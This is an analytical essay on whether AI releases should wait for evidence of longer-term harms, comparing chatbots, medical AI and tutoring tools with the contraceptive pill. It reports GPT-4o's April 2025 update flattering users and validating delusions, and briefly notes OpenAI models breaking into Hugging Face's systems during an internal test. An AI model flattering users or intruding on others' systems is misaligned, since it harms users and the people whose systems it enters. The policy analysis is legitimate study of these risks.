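*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15 per cent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

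These large numbers don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because among 800 million people, many will be in crisis in any week whatever software they use. The FDA had the same problem with its early reports of clots, since some women would have had clots without the pill. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* took the 560,000 to be people seeking help from the chatbot, which the figures don't show either.

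OpenAI can't fill this gap from its own records, because it looks for signs of crisis in conversations, and people who don't use ChatGPT have no conversations to check. A fair comparison would need a measure recorded the same way for users and non-users, such as hospital admissions in the Danish registries.

It would also need many people. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of similar non-users also show signs of planning suicide each week, and that ChatGPT raises the rate by a fifth, to 0.18 per cent. That would mean 240,000 more people every week among 800 million users. By the formula used earlier for a stroke trial, detecting this increase would take about 287,000 person-weeks in each group, or 72,000 people for four weeks. Each group would be 35 times the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, and the true requirement would be larger because a person in crisis one week is likely to be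 in crisis the next.

The chatbot could also be helping some of these people. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a new version of its default model, and that the changes cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent. The replies improved, but this does not show that fewer people came to harm.

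### Three days in April

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to praise almost any idea users gave it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it was supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later admitted, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

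OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update on 28 April. By the next day it had finished for all free users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), which put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million. OpenAI could act faster than the FDA could have on the high-dose pills because a company that runs its product on its own computers can change every user's version at once.

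OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update. The company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. The results of Kirk and colleagues' trial fit this explanation, since warm models appeared much more appealing in ratings from the first session than they did a month later.

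Users noticed the flattery within days, so OpenAI would not have needed a long trial to catch it. In that way it was more like the nausea that women noticed on the first pills than like a blood clot. The company needed a test that measured flattery and a rule that a bad result would block the release. It is much harder to find out how the update affected people who acted on its advice, and withdrawing the update did not answer that question.

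Some other failures that seem to need time to appear are also easy to look for before release. For example, a tester can simulate a very long conversation in an afternoon. *Helping people when they need it most* describes OpenAI's work to make its safeguards hold up in long conversations and carry over from one conversation to the next.

### Doctors who look for polyps

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now highlight suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported what happened to experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Zhou (2025) sets out the results in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

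The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found growths in about 39 more patients in the second period.

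The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when such a system is running, which could be how this happens. But the study by Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that it is unclear how patients came to be examined without AI once the system was available. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

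The one known difference between the patients was that men made up 38 per cent of them before the AI was introduced and 45 per cent after. This doesn't explain the drop, because men are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. When the researchers adjusted for this and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced.

The drop may also have mattered less for patients than it seems. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate in both periods, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

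Okumura and colleagues found no such loss in a three-year study of more than 4,700 examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even when they worked without AI, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not erode doctors' skills. It also notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI system.

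The two studies disagree, and neither used random assignment to test what happens to doctors' skills. Three years is a much better period than three months for detecting a lasting loss, but the Polish study covered several centres. Nobody yet knows whether the Polish doctors lost any skill permanently.

Even if doctors do lose skill, that loss has to be weighed against the benefit of using AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. If the AI is always available, patients could be better off with a doctor who depends on it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate this benefit, because doctors who had got used to AI may have searched less well without it. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without examining each trial.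 Her own hospital found no benefit from such a system in a three-month trial and stopped using it.

### Three tutoring trials

Education has the most trials of any of these subjects, and the three best-known from 2026 came to three different answers.

Google DeepMind published the most encouraging trial in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Stronger pupils gained most. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), the economist David Deming calls the gains huge and says pupils and teachers reportedly loved the tool. The comparison group had ordinary lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra structure rather than the AI. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and Google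 DeepMind makes the tool.

Five months later, Google began rolling out the same feature to every Google Classroom in the world, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*. Unlike most AI products, the feature had a randomised result behind it before this expansion, but the result came from one country, where schools differ a great deal from those in places such as Tennessee.

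*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest of the three trials. For two years, randomly chosen pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools used the maths website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial lessons. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils in other studies have gained from Khan Academy without AI. So the website seems to have helped, but the AI seems to have added little.

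Few pupils used the AI tutor often. Almost all tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the difficulty is getting pupils to use a tutor at all. A harm that depends on heavy use would also have been hard to detect in this trial.

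The third trial found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would give students an AI assistant in the autumn of 2025. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for it was weaker. Students with access also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, and the drop in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university.

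Only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant. Brendan Bartanen, an education professor who is enthusiastic about AI in his own teaching, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) that such low use makes the result hard to believe. His doubt is reasonable, because if the whole effect came from the students who used the assistant, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which would put a middling student in the bottom 1 per cent.

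Access might have lowered grades in some other way, for instance if having an official AI assistant made students feel freer to use other chatbots. The result could also be due to chance, since a few strict graders among only 30 instructors could shift the average. Most instructors had also left the assistant in a mode that simply gives answers. The trial is a good reason not to assume that giving students a chatbot will help them, but it is weak evidence that using one harmed them.

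One of the same researchers, Jing Liu, studied a maths tutor called Goblins with 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona over a whole school year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who solved fewer. Teachers and pupils decided how much to use the tutor, so the keener pupils may have done better anyway.

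### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review*, by a Stanford team (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), found 52 papers on AI in schools that could test cause and effect. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the total as 1,686 papers, so those 52 were 3 per cent.

The number of papers on AI in K-12 education is rising fast, from 20 in the previous review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues. Those 20 mostly concerned adults or pupils outside the United States, and some tested people in a single 20-minute session, according to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). People usually did better while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Almost none of the research looked at children's social and emotional development.

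Deming read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised, and became more hopeful. By his count, 49 were broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers had been hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies with plans registered in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same share. The check is sensible, but with only 14 studies the true share could be from about 35 to 87 per cent.

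Counting positive studies can also mislead when most of them are short and test people on work they did with the AI's help. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier studies of AI in education. All of them reached a positive conclusion, but the audit found serious flaws in this research that peer reviewers had missed.

### The missing white-collar jobs

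*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups say employers are mostly holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

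AI may be part of the reason, but the estimate can't show how much. It compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with a projected 33.4 million, a gap of 4.5 per cent. A slowdown in growth of about 0.7 percentage points a year since 2019, for any reason, would account for the whole gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

The timing casts some doubt on AI as the main cause. The decline began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out and one month after GPT-4, when few employers could have reorganised their offices around AI. AI could still have caused a growing part of the gap later.

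A more useful finding is that, in the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but had hardly changed across the wider economy. This resembles economists' comparison of states with and without early access to the pill, because a slump that hit every industry equally would not produce this difference. But industries that took up AI early may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Nor did an accident of law decide which industries got AI first, since ChatGPT became available across the United States on the same day.

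If employers do hire fewer beginners, the largest effect may be a shortage of people with the experience for senior posts years later, which four years of data can't show.

### What a longer trial could have caught

A trial lasting between a month and a school term could have revealed several of these effects before release. Kirk and colleagues showed in four weeks that warm chatbots become less appealing even as users grow more attached to them. The possible loss of skill in Poland appeared within three months. The provost at Maryland asked for a trial before offering the AI assistant to all 40,000 students.

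Most of the delay in these cases came from starting studies late and publishing them slowly, not from waiting for the harm to develop. Budzyń and colleagues had all their data by March 2022 and published in August 2025. The Maryland trial covered one term, but its results came out about ten months after the term ended. By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model the assistant ran on, with much newer models. Starting sooner and publishing faster would have helped at least as much as a longer trial.

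Trials before release also have the advantage that every participant is new to the product, which is no longer true afterwards. Nearly half of the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and a third of those in Kirk and colleagues' trial had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. As in the later trials of the pill, people who had already reacted badly may not have volunteered.

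Other effects appear only when very many people use AI. Rare crises are one example, and changes in hiring are another.

Deming describes a third, from a course at Brown University where the professor had banned AI. Students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam and 49 per cent on a supervised final. The two exams were different and many students dropped the course in between, so the gap is not a measure of cheating. But Deming thinks some students used AI because they expected their classmates to and didn't want to fall behind, a kind of pressure that a small trial can't create.

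The table gives the longest exposure in the studies described here. Delays run from ChatGPT's release to publication, except for GPT-4o and colonoscopy, where they run from the day the update or the AI system was introduced. British researchers published firm evidence on clots almost seven years after the pill's American approval.

| Possible harm | Longest exposure studied | Evidence that AI is the cause | Delay |
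|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance and lower wellbeing | 4 weeks in randomised trials, about a year in a survey | Good for growing attachment to warmer chatbots; no average harm to wellbeing from warmth; weak for heavy use | 2 years 4 months to 3 years 10 months |
| Suicidal or psychotic crises | Weekly counts only | None, because there is no comparison group | 2 years 11 months to the first figures |
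| Flattery by GPT-4o | 3 days | Strong for the model's behaviour, none for lasting effects on users | Days |
| Loss of doctors' skill | 3 months in the study that found a loss, 3 years in the one that did not | Weak and conflicting | About 3½ years |
| Less learning | 2 years | Randomised trials, with results from clear benefit to possible harm | 3 years 7 months to 3 years 11 months |
| Fewer white-collar jobs | About 3½ years of national employment data | Very weak | 4 years, and still unresolved |

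## Should AI releases wait for longer-horizon harm data?

Waiting for more data protects people from a product's harms but also denies them its benefits. Whether they end up better off depends on what they use in the meantime and whether anyone learns something during the wait. Researchers eventually measured the pill's main harm well enough to work out whether waiting would have left people better off.

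### The pill's break-even point

After tracing blood clots to the pill, British investigators estimated that in the 1960s the clots caused about three extra deaths a year for every 100,000 women taking it. The pill also prevented pregnancies, which carried their own risk. In 1960 about 37 American women died in pregnancy or childbirth for every 100,000 live births.

Suppose women on the pill, including those who forget tablets, have 2.7 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, and that the same women would have p pregnancies per 100 woman-years with whatever they would use instead. Among 100,000 users, the pill then prevents this many deaths a year:

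1,000 × (p − 2.7) × 37 ÷ 100,000 = 0.37 × (p − 2.7)

The result is three when p is 10.8, so the pill saved lives on balance only if a woman's alternative led to more than about 11 pregnancies per 100 woman-years.

| Pregnancies per 100 woman-years with the alternative | Deaths from pregnancy that the pill prevents, per 100,000 users a year | Deaths from clots that it causes | Net effect of the pill |
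|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.1 more deaths |
| 11 | 3.1 | 3 | About even |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3 | 3.4 fewer deaths |
| 80 (roughly, no contraception) | 28.6 | 3 | 25.6 fewer deaths |

A woman who used a diaphragm very carefully may therefore have been safer without the pill, while a woman with no reliable alternative was much safer with it.

The break-even point is approximate. It rises to about 19 for a healthy woman with a good doctor, whose risk in childbirth was half the average, and also if clots were twice as common, which may have been true of the original 10-milligram Enovid. It falls to about 7 for younger women, whose risk of a fatal clot was one in 67,000 a year. If a fifth of pregnancies end without a live birth, the average figure rises from 11 to 13.

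The sum also counts only deaths. It leaves out women who survived a clot or a stroke, women injured in childbirth, and the value of choosing when to have a child. It also counts every pregnancy the pill prevented as permanently avoided. Bailey found that women with early access to the pill eventually had about as many children as other women, so some of them delayed the risk of childbirth rather than avoiding it.

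If the FDA had withheld the pill for one more year from the five million American women who were taking it in 1965, about 150 of them would have avoided a fatal clot. But about 320 more would have died in pregnancy or childbirth if their alternatives to the pill allowed 20 pregnancies per 100 woman-years, for a net loss of 170 lives. If those alternatives allowed only five, about 43 more would have died, and the delay would have saved more than 100 lives overall.

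Researchers would not have found the clots in the extra year either, unless someone had run a far larger trial than anyone was planning. A lower dose would have helped under either assumption, as long as it still prevented pregnancy, but researchers learned which doses were safer only by comparing women already taking different doses.

### How far the comparison with medicines holds

In 2023 the scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for an FDA-like system for AI, and others have made similar proposals since. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether such a system would work. It describes the core of the FDA's approach as two powers that depend on each other: the regulator can make a company test its product, and can refuse permission to sell it if results are poor. The power to refuse gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also make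 more profit from new products than old ones, so they always have another application coming and want the regulator to trust them.

Both incentives would probably affect AI developers too. There are only a few of them at the frontier, and they release new models constantly.

With AI, it is less clear what the regulator would be approving. Every tablet of Enovid contained the same ingredients, so investigators could combine results from thousands of women. AI developers keep changing their models, and customers can change them further, for example by training them on their own data or connecting them to software that lets them act. Carpenter and Ezell ask which of these changes would make a model a new product. If a regulator had approved GPT-4o once, under that name, the approval would also have covered the April 2025 version that flattered its users.

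Versions also change before a long study can end, but researchers can partly address this by studying a feature that many models share. The British investigators could not wait years for results on each brand of pill, so they grouped the brands by oestrogen dose. Kirk and colleagues did something similar by varying a chatbot's warmth. Their results should be informative about any warm chatbot, though less so about one that also differs in other ways.

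Another difference is who gets hurt. The pill's clots occurred in women who took it, so each woman could in principle weigh the risk against the benefit to her. Carpenter and Ezell say drug regulation may fit AI badly partly because AI's risks could spread from one person to another. Someone who has never used a chatbot can lose a job because an employer uses one, or lose savings in a cyberattack that a model made easier. A leaflet warning users would not help that person, and an ordinary randomised trial would not detect the harm because the comparison group would be affected too.

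The worst harms may not have a known probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which people can assign a probability, from uncertainty, to which they can't. Carpenter and Ezell think much of the danger from AI may be uncertain in this sense, and that some of it may be hard even to imagine. They compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

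Experience so far is weak evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose no AI system has caused a global catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT came out. By the rule of three, that record alone lets us rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, catastrophes a year. Even that overstates the evidence, because the models of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026.

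Drug regulators have an advantage over people assessing AI releases because they usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage. But this advantage is easy to exaggerate, because in 1960 the FDA was worried about cancer when the danger was blood clots. It eventually helped that doctors could already recognise a clot in a patient, which they could not have done with a harm nobody had seen before.

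AI can also be dangerous before its release. A drug shelved after failing its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves could copy a model that its developer has decided not to release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during an internal test, so delaying public release would not have prevented the break-in.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI, and they expect regulators to get better at it with practice. But they warn that even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the studies they owe. Of 85 follow-up commitments for drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 five years later and had submitted another eight for FDA review.

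### Records, experiments and recalls

In some ways AI is easier to study than the pill. In the 1960s nobody had a list of the women taking the pill, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep a record of every conversation. It can also give a new version to randomly chosen users and leave the rest with the old one. The comparison group still has a working chatbot, whereas women who took a placebo instead of the pill risked getting pregnant.

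Size is also much less of an obstacle. Detecting a 20% rise in signs of suicide planning would take 144,000 people for a month, or about one in 5,600 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. Such a trial would compare two versions of the chatbot, so it would not show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. It would also detect only what appears in conversations, so the company would have to ask people about loneliness or lost skills. The participants ought to know they are in a trial, which the women in Río Piedras did not, according to PBS.

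A company can also withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

These advantages disappear when a company lets people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model on their own computers, and the company can neither see what they do with it nor recall it. OpenAI could not have recalled the full version of GPT-2 after releasing it in November 2019, however badly people had misused it. Carpenter and Ezell note that the people who use such models often lack the resources and structure that would let a regulator check on them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards are left.

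### When waiting pays

Whether a company should wait depends heavily on whether it can withdraw the model after release. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 10 units a month for five years, but has a one in ten chance of doing hidden harm worth 60 units a month, which a six-month study would reveal. The average value is 10 − 6, or 4 units a month, so releasing the model looks worthwhile even after accounting for the possible harm.

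If the company can withdraw the model, it does best to release it at once and study the users. The first six months are worth 6 × 4 = 24 on average. The company then keeps the model only if the study finds nothing, so the remaining 54 months are worth 54 × 10 × 0.9 = 486 on average, for a total of 510. A company that studies volunteers for six months before releasing the model gives up the 24 from those first months.

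If the company can't withdraw the model, an immediate release is worth only 60 × 4 = 240, because in the bad case the harm continues for all five years. Waiting is still worth 486, since the company can decide never to release the model.

| | Release now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|
| The company can withdraw the model | 510 | 486 |
| The company cannot withdraw it | 240 | 486 |
| The company cannot withdraw it, and the wait reveals nothing | 240 | 216 |

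Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Here the option to hold the model back is worth 246 units, but only if the company learns something during the wait. If the harm appears only when a very large number of people use the model, a small study will miss it, and the company will release a harmful model after a six-month delay.

The numbers are invented, and different ones can change the answer. If the possible harm exceeds 100 units a month, the average value of the first six months is negative, and waiting for the study is better even when the company can withdraw the model. Withdrawal also stops only further harm and cannot reverse a death or give a student back two years of schooling.

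The example still suggests that waiting for harm data makes most sense when a model's weights will be downloadable and researchers suspect a harm that would show up within a few months, such as growing dependence on a warm chatbot. The case for waiting is weak for effects on employment, because no trial before release could measure them.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the broader problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1960 the FDA could have insisted on a different dose of the pill, but it had no reason to think that the dose affected the risk of clots. By 1988 the FDA's advisers knew that it did, yet American doctors were still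 prescribing the strongest pills.

Fast withdrawal eases this problem for a single version of a chatbot, but much less for the technology as a whole. If it turns out in 2035 that offices stopped training beginners because AI did their work, a company could switch off the model responsible in an afternoon, but the offices would still have no experienced staff. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct easily if they prove wrong, which implies that delay matters most for the changes that would be hardest to undo.

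### Approval before release

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argued on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI should require approval. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports his comparison with drugs. He said a company can't sell a new drug until it convinces the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and something like a billion dollars. Hinton thinks AI companies should have to do at least as much. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) also describes the proposal as an FDA-style approval system.

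The strongest argument for requiring permission before release is that it would shift the burden of proof to the company. Today a company can release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and the company has most of the information. If it needed permission, it would have to produce evidence, which someone with no stake in the sale would judge. Earlier in 2026, Hinton told a conference in Geneva that opponents of regulation were spending huge sums to persuade the public that regulation merely slows progress, according to Black Belt News Network (2026).

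But an approval system would reveal longer-horizon harms only if it required evidence about them. Searle needed FDA approval for the pill in 1960, and the review still missed the risk of blood clots. The FDA also refused to consider the pill's social effects, because the law gave it no authority to do so. An AI regulator that tested only for cyberattacks and biological weapons would also miss dependence on chatbots.

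Timing is also a problem. Hinton guesses that the situation may become much worse in only a year or two, and building a regulator with the staff and methods to judge the evidence could easily take that long.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a lighter and faster review by a standards body. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the industry would fund the body, which would be modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would share their models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, so it could test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Hassabis hoped to have it running within months. Like the American government's 30-day review, these tests would not cover effects that take months to develop in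 people.

### A wait of 14 days, or 90

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with a "speed limit". After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The purpose is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster than people can follow.

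The waiting period would delay work inside the company, but it would not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing a model to the public on the day it finished training. Under other parts of the plan, government or licensed private testers could block a release or even internal training, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to make later ones more capable, though its safety and security staff can still use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training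 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, improve. The pause can end without any study of how the models affect ordinary users.

| Proposal or practice | What has to wait | How long | Main concern |
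|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton's approval system | Public release | Until a regulator accepts that the model is safe | Catastrophe |
| Hassabis's standards body | Public release | Up to 30 days | Hacking, biological weapons and deception |
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Loss of control |
| Anthropic's experiment | Use of a model to improve later ones | 14 days | Loss of control |
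| Anthropic's pause | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve | Misuse |

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then postpone the disaster by 84 days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 12 to 18 months. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

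If his assumption is right, this is hard to answer. But his calculation treats the extra time only as delay, and Amodei wants to use it to make the models safer. He had already argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that the ability to prevent harm needs time to catch up with what the models can do. Some evidence suggests that a company can use a delay this way. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its six-week postponement, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That figure does not show how serious the problems were, and fixing them does not prove that a much more capable model would be safe.

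A fixed waiting period can also end before the safety work is done. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with each company having to prove its safeguards are adequate before it crosses the next threshold. This requirement would hold until the safeguards were adequate, however long that took. But someone has to decide when a company has met it, and a company that judges its own safeguards has a strong reason to find them good enough.

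A fixed wait would yield harm data only if it applied to public release and someone ran a trial during it. Ninety days would be plenty for a trial like Kirk and colleagues' four-week one, but probably too short for an effect like the rise in antidepressant use among Danish women, which peaked at about six months.

### Release and monitoring

The main argument for releasing a model and monitoring it is that some harms appear only once people use a product. Blood clots from the pill are an example, as are any effects of AI on hiring. On this view, a company that keeps good records and can withdraw a model quickly would learn more from a month of real use than from a year of tests, and its users would have the benefits in the meantime.

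This only works if someone collects the right evidence. Carpenter and Ezell mention that a US government advisory committee proposed a reporting system for AI incidents, based on the FDA's system for adverse drug reactions. Such a system could draw attention to an unusual event, as doctors' letters about clots did, but it could not show whether chatbots make depression more common.

A slow reaction also does more harm when a product has more users. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million users caused three deaths a year per 100,000 users, the rate at which the pill caused fatal clots. That would be 24,000 deaths a year, or about 66 a day. In less than three days, the chatbot would kill as many people as the pill's clots did in a year among five million American women. Monitoring would have to find the harm very quickly, or the company would have to start with far fewer users.

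Releasing a model to a small group first and then gradually expanding access would keep most of the advantages of real use and limit the number of people at risk. But this approach requires the company to stop expanding when the results are bad or missing, and no regulator can currently order an American AI company to study dependence or lost skills before it expands.

### Lost benefits and regulatory capture

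Opponents of waiting point out that people miss out on benefits while they wait, and even Amodei accepts this. In his September essay he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine that much, a general delay of a few months could lead to a great many deaths.

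Delaying a particular release usually does much less harm. People lose the new model's advantage over the one they already have, for as long as the delay lasts. Medical researchers could also get the new model early while the public waits. The harm from waiting for the pill also depended on how good the alternative was, and the previous version of a chatbot is often a close substitute for the next one.

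David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, objects to approval rules on other grounds. He told CBS that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to the companies' calls for a slowdown in September. He said they can agree among themselves not to build superintelligence if they don't want to. In his view, they don't need an exemption from competition law or an approval process in place of product liability, because liability and the market already discipline them.

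The advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict the harm or decide which version of a model counts as a new product. The European Union is relying on liability more heavily. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence.

But a claimant generally still has to show that the product caused the injury, which is very hard for the harms that took longest to establish. If a product multiplies a risk by RR, the relative risk, it caused (RR − 1) ÷ RR of the cases among its users. American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so a claimant relying on statistics alone needs that share to exceed 50 per cent, which requires a relative risk above 2. For the pill's clots, with a relative risk of about 6, the share is 83 per cent, so a woman with a clot could argue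 that the pill had probably caused it. For antidepressant use in Denmark, with a relative risk of 1.23, it would be 19 per cent even if the whole association were causal. A company could therefore cause hundreds of extra cases of depression per 100,000 users without any user being able to win on the statistics alone.

Amodei wants AI companies to face both regulation and liability. He writes that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Many countries already regulate medicines in roughly this way, where, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, approval exists alongside other kinds of legal control.

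Sacks also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that large companies can afford and new competitors can't. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that the costs are fixed, so a large company with one family of models can absorb them while the makers of many small custom models can't. He is right that fixed costs are harder for small companies to absorb. If approval cost the billion dollars that Hinton mentioned, that would be $1.25 per user for a chatbot with 800 million users and $1,000 per user for one with a million.

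Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of the objection. But they would exempt many small models that people can download and nobody can recall. A regulator would have to accept some of that risk or impose some of the cost.

Like Sacks, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf blames much of the danger on unregulated companies competing for investors' money, and sees Anthropic's position as a reason not to leave the decision to them. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the details closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

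### Competition with China

Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. According to Parekh, he estimates that the United States rarely leads China by more than six to twelve months.

A wait that slows development could use up that lead. In the worst case, where American companies make no progress during each wait and Chinese companies don't wait at all, waits of 60 to 90 days per generation would eliminate a six-month lead in two or three generations and a twelve-month lead in four to six. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could use older models to keep improving their new ones during the wait. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants tighter controls on exports to China and more cooperation with China on safety.

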